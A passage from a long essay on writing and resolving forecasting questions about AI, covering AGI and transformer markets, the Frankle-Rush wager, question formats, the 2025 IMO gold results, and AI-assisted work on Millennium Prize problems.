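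The prices are weak evidence of how much the wording matters. The original has had about 2,100 traders and the duplicate about 70, so a few people's bets could account for the whole gap between the two prices. The original stood at 67% in January 2025, 53% that July and 48% in March 2026. The duplicate stood at 62% in August 2025 and 55% in October, so it was probably the higher of the two that summer, despite its strict rules about parts. One possible reason is that the original requires "blind chess". A trader argued that no grandmaster would agree to play without a board against a model that might win. The creator pointed out that Magnus Carlsen had already played ChatGPT on those terms, and someone replied that Carlsen did so because losing was inconceivable.

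### Who decides, and what if the method is secret?

The rules of the market on whether the first AGI will be a transformer cover almost every difficult case. A hybrid network qualifies only if attention does more than half of the mixing, measured by number of weights, as described earlier. If several models work together, the rules apply to the one that does most of the reasoning and planning. The market's creator decides which model that is after consulting technical sources.

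Jamba, a model that AI21 Labs released in 2024, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, so it clearly fails the test. But counting weights may be a poor way to judge what the attention layers contribute. A network could depend on a few of them to retrieve exact details from far back in a document and use the other layers for everything else. The rules also accept linear attention, a variant that needs less computation, and reject recurrence, although programmers can write linear attention as a recurrence and get the same output. The test gives a definite answer for most published designs, but for borderline designs the answer depends partly on how the developers describe the mathematics.

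The Manifold market relies on the developers' own description in unclear cases, so a company that wants to seem original could turn a YES into a NO by advertising its system as "post-transformer". A question's author could instead choose to resolve NO, resolve YES or void the question when the design is secret. Resolving NO or YES makes the price partly a forecast of secrecy, lowering it in the first case and raising it in the second. Voiding is usually fairer, though it can still distort the price, as the worked example below shows. The Manifold market already voids if there is no AGI by 2049, so its price is a credit probability, conditional on AGI arriving by then. That price fell from 51% to 44% in about three weeks in early 2026.

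Even carefully written rules need someone to apply them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a staff member decides at Kalshi, while at Polymarket token holders may vote on the outcome. Scott Alexander argues in the post that no question writer can foresee every situation. One of his examples is a Polymarket question on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, on which traders bet more than $100 million. The answer depended partly on whether news organisations called his jacket a suit. Most wouldn't at first, then some did, and the voters switched sides several times before settling on NO. A clause that relies on the media to say what counts as an LLM could lead to a similar dispute.

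The people who resolve a question should at least have no money on the answer. The chess market's creator promised not to bet on it and offered refunds to traders who felt betrayed by the 2023 rules. If a question is about a secret design, its author should also say in advance what evidence is enough and whether a developer can show it to the resolver in confidence. Some questions borrow the rules of a prize competition, which saves work but ties the answer to decisions that the organisers make for their own reasons. Authors should also be careful with clauses about how much human help is allowed.

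### The Frankle and Rush wager

Two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, made a public bet about transformers that will be settled on 1 January 2027. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still holds the best results on most benchmark tasks in natural language processing on that date, and Rush wins otherwise.

Rush explained his side of the bet to Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*. He had become interested in S4, a relative of Mamba that did well on some tasks. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and concluded that nothing important about the core design was different. He hoped that a small laboratory would invent something new, but he already expected to lose. Training a very large model takes years of planning, so companies avoid risky changes, and chip makers then build hardware for the design that everyone uses. A better design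 could therefore exist in 2027 without being the leading one. Rush called the wager as much a bet on the sociology of science as on language processing.

The wager's terms leave unclear which models count. Potts asked about diffusion models, which start from noise and refine it in steps. Rush wasn't sure whether one built mainly from attention layers would count, and said he would have to ask Frankle. One trader on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, which copies the wager, complained that the bet's website gave no details. Another had spoken to Rush, who reportedly said that a mixture-of-experts model counts as long as the experts are transformers. Somebody also asked about Jamba, which is a harder case. "Transformer-like" might describe it because it contains real attention layers, but most of its layers work in another way. MiniMax-01, a 2025 model in the *‘self-attention’ directory*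 on the writer Gwern's website, uses linear attention in most of its layers. It counts as a transformer under the AGI market's rules, but the wager's short wording leaves this unclear.

The wager is still open as of early December 2026. The forecast on a 2024 Metaculus question about nearly the same event rose from 90% to 98%, with only 19 forecasters. The Manifold copy was at 64% in April 2026, with 129 traders. The Metaculus question leaves out the word "like", which should make YES slightly harder, yet its forecast is much higher. So the gap probably reflects small numbers of forecasters and doubts about how the creator would rule more than disagreement about transformers.

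Vague terms do less harm in a bet between two people than in a public market. If a hybrid leads on New Year's Day, Frankle and Rush can talk and agree to call it a draw, but more than a hundred traders who have never met can't settle a market that way.

### Four forms of question

A question writer who wants to know whether AGI will arrive by 2036 and what part LLMs will play in it can ask in at least four ways.

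| Form | Example | What the price gives | When it is void |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | Will AGI arrive by 2036? If so, will an LLM be first? | Arrival and credit | The second half, if there is no AGI |
| Named routes | What will reach AGI first by 2036: an LLM, other deep learning, something else, or nothing? | A win probability for each route | Never |
| Conditional | If LLMs miss a stated milestone by 2030, will AGI arrive by 2036? | Arrival, given the condition | If LLMs reach the milestone |
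| Bundled | Will an LLM be the first AGI by 2036? | The win probability for LLMs | Never |

**Bundled questions** are the easiest to write and to answer, and all the trading goes into one price, but NO covers two different outcomes. In the ten-year example from the previous section, the right price is 39%. The other 61% combines a 29% chance that a new paradigm reaches the target first with a 32% chance that nobody reaches it. Someone who hears only "39%" can't tell how likely each of these is, though they call for different plans. A bundled question is fine for a reader who needs only the probability of YES.

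**A question with several named routes** gives each route its own probability. A reader can then calculate the credit probability by dividing the LLM figure by the total for all routes. The routes mustn't overlap, so the author has to decide in advance where a hybrid belongs. The list also has to include "something else", because a method nobody has thought of may reach the target first.

Separate prices can also contradict each other. In Manifold's *Which of these Language Models will beat me at chess?*, traders bet on many answers in one market, and several can be right. In April 2026, traders put the chance that some model announced before 2030 would beat the creator at 79%, but the chance that such a model with downloadable weights would do so at 80%. The second chance can't be higher than the first, because it covers only some of the same models. A one-point error is harmless, but errors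 can add up across ten rarely traded routes. When only one route can win, the site should make the prices add up to 100%.

**A pair of questions**, one about the outcome and one about the route, gives the outcome its own market price and keeps disputes about the method from affecting how the outcome question resolves. If the resolver can't decide whether the first AGI was an LLM, people who forecast only its arrival still get their score. But the route question may attract few traders because it will often be void.

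*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter article, explains why traders may leave a route question mispriced. Money in a prediction market can't earn interest elsewhere, while a savings account might pay 4% a year. Suppose a route question stands at 50%, a trader is sure the right figure is 60%, and there is a one-in-three chance that the question will count at all. Buying at 50 cents gives an expected gain of 20% if the question counts and nothing if it doesn't, which averages just under 7%. If the money is tied up for ten years, the savings account would have earned 48%, so the trader has no financial reason to correct the price. Sites like Metaculus avoid this problem because people don't stake money there, but a forecaster still has little reason to spend an afternoon on a question that probably won't produce a score.

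**Conditional questions** have the same weakness. They are useful for finding out what forecasters would believe after some piece of news. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* explains how to make a pair by linking two existing yes-or-no questions. The difference between the "if yes" and "if no" forecasts usually isn't the effect of the first event on the second.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a government may fund a large research programme on alternatives to LLMs, and that the programme would raise the chance of AGI by 2036 by ten percentage points whatever else happens. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that LLMs stall.

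| | Chance of funding | AGI by 2036 without the programme | AGI by 2036 with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs stall | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| LLMs keep improving | 20% | 70% | 80% |

If the programme goes ahead, LLMs have probably stalled, so the chance of AGI is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%. If it doesn't, they probably haven't, so the chance is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 60%. The conditional prices would be correct, but a minister who took them as advice would wrongly conclude that the programme delays AGI, when it raises the chance by 10 percentage points whether or not LLMs have stalled. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* compares this to vitamin D. People with high levels die less often, but largely because they also tend to be richer and healthier.

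An experiment on Manifold showed how wrong such prices can be. The blogger Dynomight had proposed a market on whether each of two coins would land heads. The coin with the higher price would be flipped, and bets on the other would be void. The second coin was slightly less likely to land heads, but traders would learn its bias before the choice. If the coin was bad, its price would fall and bets on it would be returned. A bet on it was therefore likely to count only if the coin was good, and its price rose to 90%. The newsletter objected that real decisions seldom come with known odds or a well-timed revelation. But a question such as "If this company abandons LLMs, will it reach AGI by 2036?" is partly similar. The company will probably switch only after private tests have gone well, so a high price wouldn't mean that other companies should switch too.

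Alexander suggests a partial remedy, which is to add a second set of markets on what the conditional prices will be just before the decision. Everyone would know by then whether LLMs had stalled, so the expected prices in the example would average 55% with the programme and 45% without it, which gives the true difference of ten points. This fails if the decision-maker knows something that traders don't. Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed governing by such markets, notes in Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on a random decision also avoid the problem. A funding agency could use this method if it were willing to draw lots between similar projects, but the route to AGI is unlikely to be chosen that way.

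*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) proposes a single market covering every combination of decision and outcome, so that no bets are void. This resembles the question with several named routes. The prices still show only which decisions and outcomes tend to occur together, not whether the decisions cause the outcomes.

### A worked redraft

Here is an invented question of the kind that people often post:

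> Will LLMs be enough to give us a robot that can cook dinner in any kitchen by 2032?

Suppose a question asks whether LLMs will be enough for robots to cook in any kitchen. "Enough" could mean that LLMs reach the target first, that they could have reached it, or that they reach it without help. Nobody can test a robot in "any kitchen". A NO could mean either that robots still can't cook or that they cook very well using another method. Most of these problems can be fixed by asking two questions, one about whether robots will reach the target and one about whether LLMs will get them there.

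**Outcome question: Will a robot cook dinner in unfamiliar kitchens by 31 December 2032?**

- **Task.** This resolves YES if one robot cooks at least eight out of ten dinners in a public test held by that date. Each dinner is in a different home, which neither the robot nor its developer has seen before. The organiser draws the recipes by lot on the day from a published list of 100, and the robot has two hours for each.
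- **Judges.** Three cooks who don't work for an AI or robotics company decide whether each dinner is safe to eat and matches the recipe.
- **Method.** Any method counts. Nobody may steer the robot or choose its actions, but residents may tell it where things are.
- **Evidence.** The organiser has to publish uncut video of all ten attempts by 31 March 2033. If no test meets these conditions, the question resolves NO.
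- **Resolver.** The site's administrators decide.

**Route question: If a robot passes, will a language model have chosen its steps?**

- **System.** The question concerns the first robot to pass. If two pass on the same day, the one that cooked more dinners counts, and a tie voids the question.
- **Language model.** This means a neural network whose initial training consisted mostly, by amount of computation, of predicting text. The definition is fixed as of 1 January 2027, even if people later use the term differently. The network doesn't have to be a transformer.
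- **Additions.** Later training of any kind is allowed, including training on video and robot data. So are web search, code that the model writes, and several copies of the model. Separate software may turn a step such as "lift the lid" into movements.
- **Deciding part.** The answer is YES if the language model made the final choice of most steps in the dinners that succeeded. It may consult other programs. If another program made most of the final choices, the answer is NO.
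- **Evidence.** A technical report is enough, or records that the developer shows to the panel in confidence. Product names and advertising don't count.
- **Resolver.** A panel of three researchers decides. The author names them before forecasting opens, and they may not bet on the question or work for the developer.
- **Void.** The question is void if the outcome question resolves NO, or if the panel can't establish the method by 31 December 2033.
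- **Clarifications.** The author may fill gaps in these rules but may not reverse them. A changed rule needs a new question.

Before publishing, an author should try the rules on a few imaginary winners.

| The robot that passes | Outcome | Route |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM chooses each step, and separate software moves the arms | YES | YES |
| A model trained on video predicts what each option would lead to, and an LLM picks one | YES | YES |
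| An LLM suggests options, and the video model picks one | YES | NO |
| The video model plans everything, and an LLM talks to the residents | YES | NO |
| A person takes over by remote control when the robot gets stuck | Doesn't count | No answer yet |

Some people will find it odd that the second and third robots get different answers, since they contain the same parts. The alternative is to count any robot that contains an LLM, which would also include the fourth. An author who prefers this rule should adopt it before anyone forecasts.

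The outcome price will be slightly lower than the chance that such a robot exists, because somebody also has to organise the test. Secrecy could distort the route price much more. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a robot passes using an LLM to choose its steps and a 10% chance that one passes another way. The outcome price should be 40%, and the credit probability for LLMs is 30/40, or 75%. If developers who use LLMs reveal their methods only half the time, while the others always do, the chance of a YES falls to 15%, the chance of a NO stays at 10%, and the route question should trade at 15/25, or 60%. An author who expects this can tell the panel to choose the more likely answer when the evidence is incomplete, which brings the price closer to 75% but makes more rulings open to dispute.

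## Disputed resolutions and the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. A Manifold market with about 2,900 traders on whether an AI would do this resolved YES. In a Polymarket market on what looked like the same event, NO last traded at 99.9 cents a share. Few people doubted the scores, but Polymarket's rules named two prize schemes as the source for the answer, and those schemes had their own conditions on how developers enter and publish their systems.

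### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

IMO contestants get three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day to write their proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. About one in twelve contestants wins gold, and the score needed to win it changes from year to year.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on AI safety, disagreed about whether AI would progress smoothly or in sudden jumps. In late 2021 they looked for a concrete prediction on which they differed, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In February 2022 Christiano published their probabilities that an AI would win gold by 2025. His was less than 8%, and Yudkowsky's was more than 16%.

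Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky gave an AI gold medal a 16% probability and Christiano gave it 8%, so if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky's opinion should count for twice as much as before, relative to Christiano's. Christiano called this one bit of credit, and added that losing would make him expect powerful AI sooner. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 92 to 84 in Christiano's favor, and his relative credibility would rise by only about 10%.

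Christiano at first thought a gold medal by 2025 was out of reach. He explains in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he raised his probability within a week, without any news about AI, after looking through old problems and medal cutoffs. He concluded that an AI could win gold in a lucky year without solving the hardest problems. In 2015, for example, two of the five easiest problems were geometry, which a program can often reduce to algebra, and two more were equations of familiar types. A specialised program might have scored 35 points that year without making any progress on problem 6.

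He therefore worried most that he would suffer an embarrassing defeat because of a fairly traditional theorem prover. He thought an LLM was very unlikely to solve hard problems that needed a fresh idea in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. He separately gave an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, usually problem 6.

The bet borrowed its terms from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal for testing AI on the contest. Under the proposed rules, the AI must answer in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets the same time as a human, with no internet and no partial credit, but may use any amount of hardware. It must be open source and released before the first day of the contest.

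Yudkowsky objected to the open-source rule, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a prediction come out false even though the technology existed. He restated his prediction as the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano's version was that an AI built before the contest could win gold. A system built in October 2025 could therefore satisfy Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's. Christiano later said he would have given about a 10% chance if developers had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems.

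### Silver in 2024

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 came close to a gold-medal score. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). Gold started at 29, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's latest AI models might bring us one step closer*.

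The result was further from winning the bet than the one-point gap suggests. Without partial credit, an AI's score rises seven points at a time, so winning required a fifth complete solution. The systems had also taken two to three days, and experts had first translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean.

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, a reinforcement learning algorithm that had already mastered chess and Go. It trained by attempting millions of problems and searching for proofs that Lean would accept. Formal languages have a big advantage for this kind of search because a program can try a billion proofs and have a checker automatically reject the bad ones. No human grader will read a billion proofs in ordinary language, so a system that writes them must itself judge which one to submit.

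Christiano thought the 2024 result was the kind of success he had worried about. He estimated that a system with those strengths would win gold in 10% to 20% of years.

### Christiano's conditions

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote down how he would judge it. He dropped the requirements about Lean and open source, and would accept either formal proofs or ordinary mathematical prose. The AI could write many drafts in prose but had to choose one final proof for each problem. If people translated a problem into a formal language, the translation couldn't make it easier for a human to solve, and the AI still had to find any answer the problem asked for.

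The AI had to keep to four and a half hours a day. If a developer wouldn't disclose how long its system had taken, and the system seemed to benefit from enormous amounts of computing, Christiano would assume that it had exceeded the limit.

He also defined "built before the IMO". The software and computers had to exist by then, and the developer had to have chosen the settings. A company couldn't run a hundred versions and report the one that won, but it could split its computing power among a hundred approaches within a single attempt if an automatic rule picked the answer. If a developer made its attempt within a week of the contest, he would give it the benefit of the doubt about later adjustments.

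However, a hundred companies could each make an attempt, and one success would be enough, which makes the target easier than it sounds. If ten companies each have a 5% chance and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. Accepting any one success is reasonable for a question about whether any AI can do something, but it would be a poor measure of how reliable a particular AI is.

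### Gold in 2025

Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced the company's result on 19 July, three days after the second exam. According to his statement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), an experimental LLM read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits and without tools or internet access. It solved five of the six problems. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and then had to agree on the score.

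Two days later, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported the same score for a version of Google's Gemini. It too worked in ordinary language and within the time limit, exploring several possible solutions in parallel and combining them. The IMO's coordinators graded its answers.

Both systems scored 35 points, the cutoff for gold, and neither solved problem 6, so Christiano was wrong about the medal but right about the hardest problem. If neither system had solved problem 3, they would have scored 28, and Christiano would have won unless the cutoff had also fallen. More than 15% of the human contestants solved problem 3, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years, according to Greg Burnham, a forecaster quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025).

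Before the contest, Burnham had published separate forecasts for the two routes in Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, almost entirely because the problems might happen to suit it. He gave only a 5% chance that an LLM would solve problem 3 or 6 or produce a qualitatively creative solution. Afterwards he said he hadn't expected LLMs to get better at proofs so soon. A commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* pointed out that many other forecasts hadn't separated the two routes. Traders on Manifold who bet YES in the spring won their bets, though they had often said they were counting on AlphaProof because LLMs were doing badly at proofs.

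The results met Christiano's conditions fairly comfortably. Each system had five complete solutions, so he didn't have to consider partial credit, and both announcements came within a week. Google had given Gemini a collection of good solutions to study and some general tips on IMO problems, which his conditions allowed. He had to take some things on trust. The IMO confirmed that Google's answers were complete and correct, but didn't check the system or how Google had run it, and OpenAI hadn't worked with the IMO at all. Christiano confirmed that an AI had succeeded, and the Manifold market resolved YES.

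The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on results whose methods the companies hadn't disclosed in advance. He compared the AI systems to a team of students whose leader can change the rules. The students might get several days for each problem, work together, or receive hints. The leader might submit only the best of six answers, or withdraw the team without announcing it if it does badly. Students who would struggle to win bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these. Christiano's conditions cover several of Tao's cases, including giving hints after the problems are known and picking a winner by hand. They don't cover companies that fail and don't report it, though this matters less if the question is only whether some AI can succeed.

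### One contest, several markets

The same two results meant different things under the rules of different markets.

| Market | What it required besides a gold-level score | Did the July results qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, on the bet | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges a success | Yes |
| Manifold, with a one-month deadline | Contest time, no internet, and a reliable report within a month | Yes |
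| Manifold, on public models | People outside the company could use the model | No |
| Polymarket | A win under one of two named prize schemes, on a strict reading | No, on that reading |
| Kalshi | Verification by the bodies behind the two schemes | Only if they verified it |

Under the first part of the Polymarket rules, the question would resolve YES if "any AI" got a gold medal at the IMO by the end of 2025. The rules then named the Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize, or AIMO Prize, as the resolution source. According to Struct, a site that tracks trading on Polymarket, 929 people traded about $1 million on the question. Kalshi's market, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, had about $88,000 in trades. Its rules relied on the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO Prize.

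Neither scheme was a good fit for what OpenAI and Google did. The Grand Challenge's proposed rules required open-source systems and proofs in Lean, while OpenAI's and Google's systems were private and wrote in prose. Its organisers also described the rules as "only a preliminary proposal". The AIMO Prize offers $5 million to the first AI to reach gold standard in an AIMO-approved competition. The prize runs independently of the IMO, so a gold-level score on the IMO's problems doesn't win it automatically. Under the AIMO Prize rules, its smaller progress prizes go only to teams that publish their code, methods, data and model weights.

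Months earlier, a trader had pointed out in the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* that the real-money markets were at about 30%, while Manifold was at about 70%. Another guessed that the real-money markets were about open-source AI. On Kalshi, a YES share cost about 30 cents that spring.

If all the traders had read the rules and agreed about the mathematics, the gap between the prices would have reflected the chance that a winning system also met the extra conditions. Every gold that satisfies a prize scheme is also a gold, so the prices implied a 30/70, or about 43%, chance that a gold would qualify. That looks much too high, because AlphaProof was private and open models were well behind the best private ones. A trader who thought that one gold in ten would qualify should have valued the 30-cent share at 7 cents.

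So the 30% price probably reflected trades by some people who hadn't read the rules and some who expected a lenient ruling. Manifold's traders may also have been too optimistic, or may have differed from the other market's traders in other ways. A difference between two markets' prices is a good reason to compare their rules, but it doesn't measure the effect of the rules alone.

Opinions about the mathematics were also changing quickly. The Manifold market on the bet was at 82% at one point that spring and 45% on 12 July. It fell to about 26% shortly before OpenAI's announcement, partly because nobody had heard of a serious attempt, and then jumped to 93%. These swings were larger than the gap between the platforms in the spring.

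Polymarket opened another market for 2026 with the same wording and two sources. In June 2026 YES was trading at 82 cents, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, though people had traded only about $6,000. The buyers may have expected an AI to win one of the prizes, or they may have expected a looser reading of the rules.

### Who settles a dispute

On Manifold, the market's creator let the two people in the bet decide the outcome, and the market would resolve YES if either of them acknowledged a success. Yudkowsky, who stood to gain from a YES, could therefore in principle have brought one about alone. Christiano said he wouldn't love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory because of a late attempt on the 2025 problems, but that it wouldn't be crazy and the market would probably resolve YES.

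The judges were available to answer questions, which helped. In early 2025 traders on Manifold argued about whether OpenAI's o3 could win the bet by scoring gold on the 2024 problems. One trader thought it could if OpenAI could confirm that the model had never seen the problems, because Yudkowsky had only talked about the capability existing. Another replied that o3 hadn't existed before the 2024 contest, so the attempt would break the "built before" condition, and he bet 10,000 mana on NO. Christiano then said that he would judge only the 2025 contest.

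But informal judges can be vague. One trader feared that somebody would concede "in spirit" while denying that the written terms had been met, leaving the market without a clear answer. Yudkowsky said he expected the two of them to work out who had won and to write it up in enough detail for the market to use. That was good enough for the play-money version, but a reply on Manifold explained that the criteria were "not really good enough" for the version with prizes. Manifold cancelled the prize version, so nobody won or lost on it.

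Polymarket settles persistent disputes by a vote of token holders, and Astral Codex Ten explains their incentives. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so each voter does best by guessing how the others will vote. The obvious guess is usually that they will vote for the true answer. If a question's wording supports two answers, voters look for some other signal, and a recommendation from Polymarket nearly always decides the vote.

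This went wrong in March 2025 in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. Some holders of YES shares pushed for a vote while Polymarket's staff were out of the office. An employee recommended NO with two minutes left, too late for voters to switch. The company then changed its recommendation to match the vote, and 99% of the votes went to YES. Scott Alexander, who recounts it, considers this the only case on his list in which the system truly broke down. That August, Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) reported a growing user backlash and described anonymous traders deciding outcomes by arguing in an online chatroom.

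A staff ruling at **Kalshi** is quicker, and someone is accountable for it, but staff can interpret the rules very literally. Kalshi's market on the audience for the 2025 Oscars was to settle when a major news organisation published a figure. The New York Times published one that night without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi used the earlier figure, which annoyed traders who had bet on the later, correct one.

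Metaculus might have annulled a question that relied on a prize scheme later found to be inactive. Annulment is less attractive on a real-money exchange because traders who correctly spotted the problem would lose their profit.

### The letter of a rule and its purpose

The best argument for following the wording of the Polymarket question is that people relied on it when they placed their bets. A trader who read the rules in April could see that the two prize schemes made YES much less likely, and could buy NO at around 70 cents. Resolving the question YES because of its title would transfer that trader's money to somebody who hadn't read the rules. It would also give the resolver more power, which is a serious concern if the resolver is a group of anonymous token holders who may own shares in the market.

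The argument for following the market's purpose starts with its title, because most people who see a market called "AI wins IMO gold medal" want to know what AI can do. Seeing a 0.1% chance in December 2025 would have misled them about AI's mathematical ability. A source is also normally just a place to look something up. If a question names a newspaper as its source for an election result, the newspaper's subscription rules don't affect the answer.

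The Polymarket rules can be read either way. They guaranteed a YES if either prize scheme declared a winner, but they didn't explicitly say that this was the only way to get one. A supporter of YES could therefore point to the opening promise about "any AI". But no AI literally received a medal. The IMO gives medals to students, and it confirmed only that Gemini's answers were good enough for one. On that literal reading, the opening promise could have been met only through a prize scheme, which would explain why the rules mentioned the schemes.

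On balance, the strict reading is stronger for settling bets, because the rules named both schemes from the start and did not change in July. But that reading makes the market nearly useless as a forecast of AI's ability in mathematics. Polymarket could have avoided most of the trouble by giving the market a title about winning a prize, or by clarifying the rules before the contest.

A question can also resolve incorrectly because its named source is wrong. Another Polymarket question, on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad, relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before the deadline, somebody at the institute changed the map to show a Russian advance that hadn't happened. The market resolved YES, the advance disappeared from the map, and the institute said nobody had approved the change. Following the source strictly was predictable and fair to people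 who had read the rules, but the resolution was factually wrong.

Even a careful resolver may not follow the same principle throughout. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) had just 35 traders. Its creator explained early on that the public-access rule was meant to keep information about the problems and solutions from reaching the AI. OpenAI's and Google's systems seem to have met that purpose, since both companies reported results within days and described them as fair attempts. But the systems weren't public, so they didn't meet the rule as written.

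Another team then used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was public, and reported solutions to five of the six problems. When asked whether this counted, the creator said no, because the team had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. The creator added that researchers who know the solutions can nudge a model towards them, and that a model given the full solution could just repeat it. The written test arguably favoured YES, but its purpose favoured NO, and the creator followed the purpose here after using the wording to exclude the private systems.

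Both decisions are defensible, because a rule's purpose and its wording both matter. The creator also offered a good check on the second decision. If someone found a way to win gold on the 2025 problems by prompting one of those models, and the same prompts came close to gold on the 2026 problems with the same models, the creator would admit the mistake and pay YES bettors double what they would have won. Traders on Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* had a similar argument about the same work. Some thought the software around the model should disqualify it even without the hints, because nobody had published that software before the contest.

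### One system or several

The 2024 silver-level score came from AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together. Nobody complained, because IMO markets generally didn't limit how many programs could take part. When someone asked on Manifold whether a combination of LLMs would count, a trader replied that many AI systems already contain several smaller ones.

The Metaculus question on the first general AI is stricter because it requires a "unified" system. It was still open in November 2026, so its administrators haven't yet had to decide what "unified" excludes. The hard case will probably be a language model that hands work to other programs. For example, one might pass the conversation, knowledge and programming tests but call a separate robot controller to assemble the model car. It could describe how the assembly is going, because the controller sends it reports, which would satisfy the question's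 own example of a unified system.

Someone who cares about the rule's purpose could object that the language model hasn't learned to build anything and is only using another program that can. Someone else could reply that the rule exists to exclude a bundle of unconnected programs, and these programs are connected. The administrators could settle this in advance by specifying how much the parts must share. For example, they could require the language model to notice a mistake in the assembly and correct it without help from a person. If they wait until a company has built the system, whichever reading they choose will disappoint forecasters who relied on the other.

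## Crediting a proof to an AI, a person or both

A question about whether AI will solve a famous mathematical problem usually needs a method clause that says how much human help is allowed. The wording can change the forecast. In September 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 69% chance that AI would be part of the solution to the next Millennium Prize Problem, but only a 40% chance that an AI would solve it, according to related questions listed on Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each one. At the start of 2026, only the Poincaré conjecture had an accepted solution. By the end of November 2026, AI had helped to settle two more, with very different amounts of human guidance.

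### The Navier-Stokes solution

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The prize problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as its speed, grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can happen. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and it passed a check in Lean, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The mathematicians coordinated the agents but didn't contribute as subject experts, and the computing cost at least $10 million, according to an estimate in Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

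Quanta's headline credits AI with the solution, but the sentence below it credits "Mathematicians at OpenAI". A resolver relying on news coverage could have found support for either answer on the same page.

Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the work in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. On 1 September the company heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, so it set its agents to work on all the open ones. The agents finished Navier–Stokes on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and check it.

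Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, objected. He had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and they had made a breakthrough on 15 August. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and put all their drafts into Codex. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt after information about his work reached the company. When he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on his Codex sessions, OpenAI told him that the model didn't look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. Willison adds that OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write the paper on its result, but would not invite Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor.

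A rumour that someone has solved a problem is useful because it suggests that an expensive attempt is worthwhile, but it isn't a step in a proof. Training on Buckmaster's drafts would matter much more, since the agents might then have been finishing an argument that others had begun. Outsiders can't tell from the proof which happened, because two groups working on the same equations might write similar arguments anyway, especially as Buckmaster took his starting point from published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

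The competition also changed how mathematicians announce results. A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes Lean as a time-stamp, a way to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Buckmaster held back one result because Lean hadn't verified it yet. A proof can therefore be public and checked long before anyone writes the paper that many resolution criteria require.

### Who did what in the Riemann proof

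The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%, as described in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. After its first 650 ideas failed, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, while Sumner sent little more than encouragement such as "keep going".

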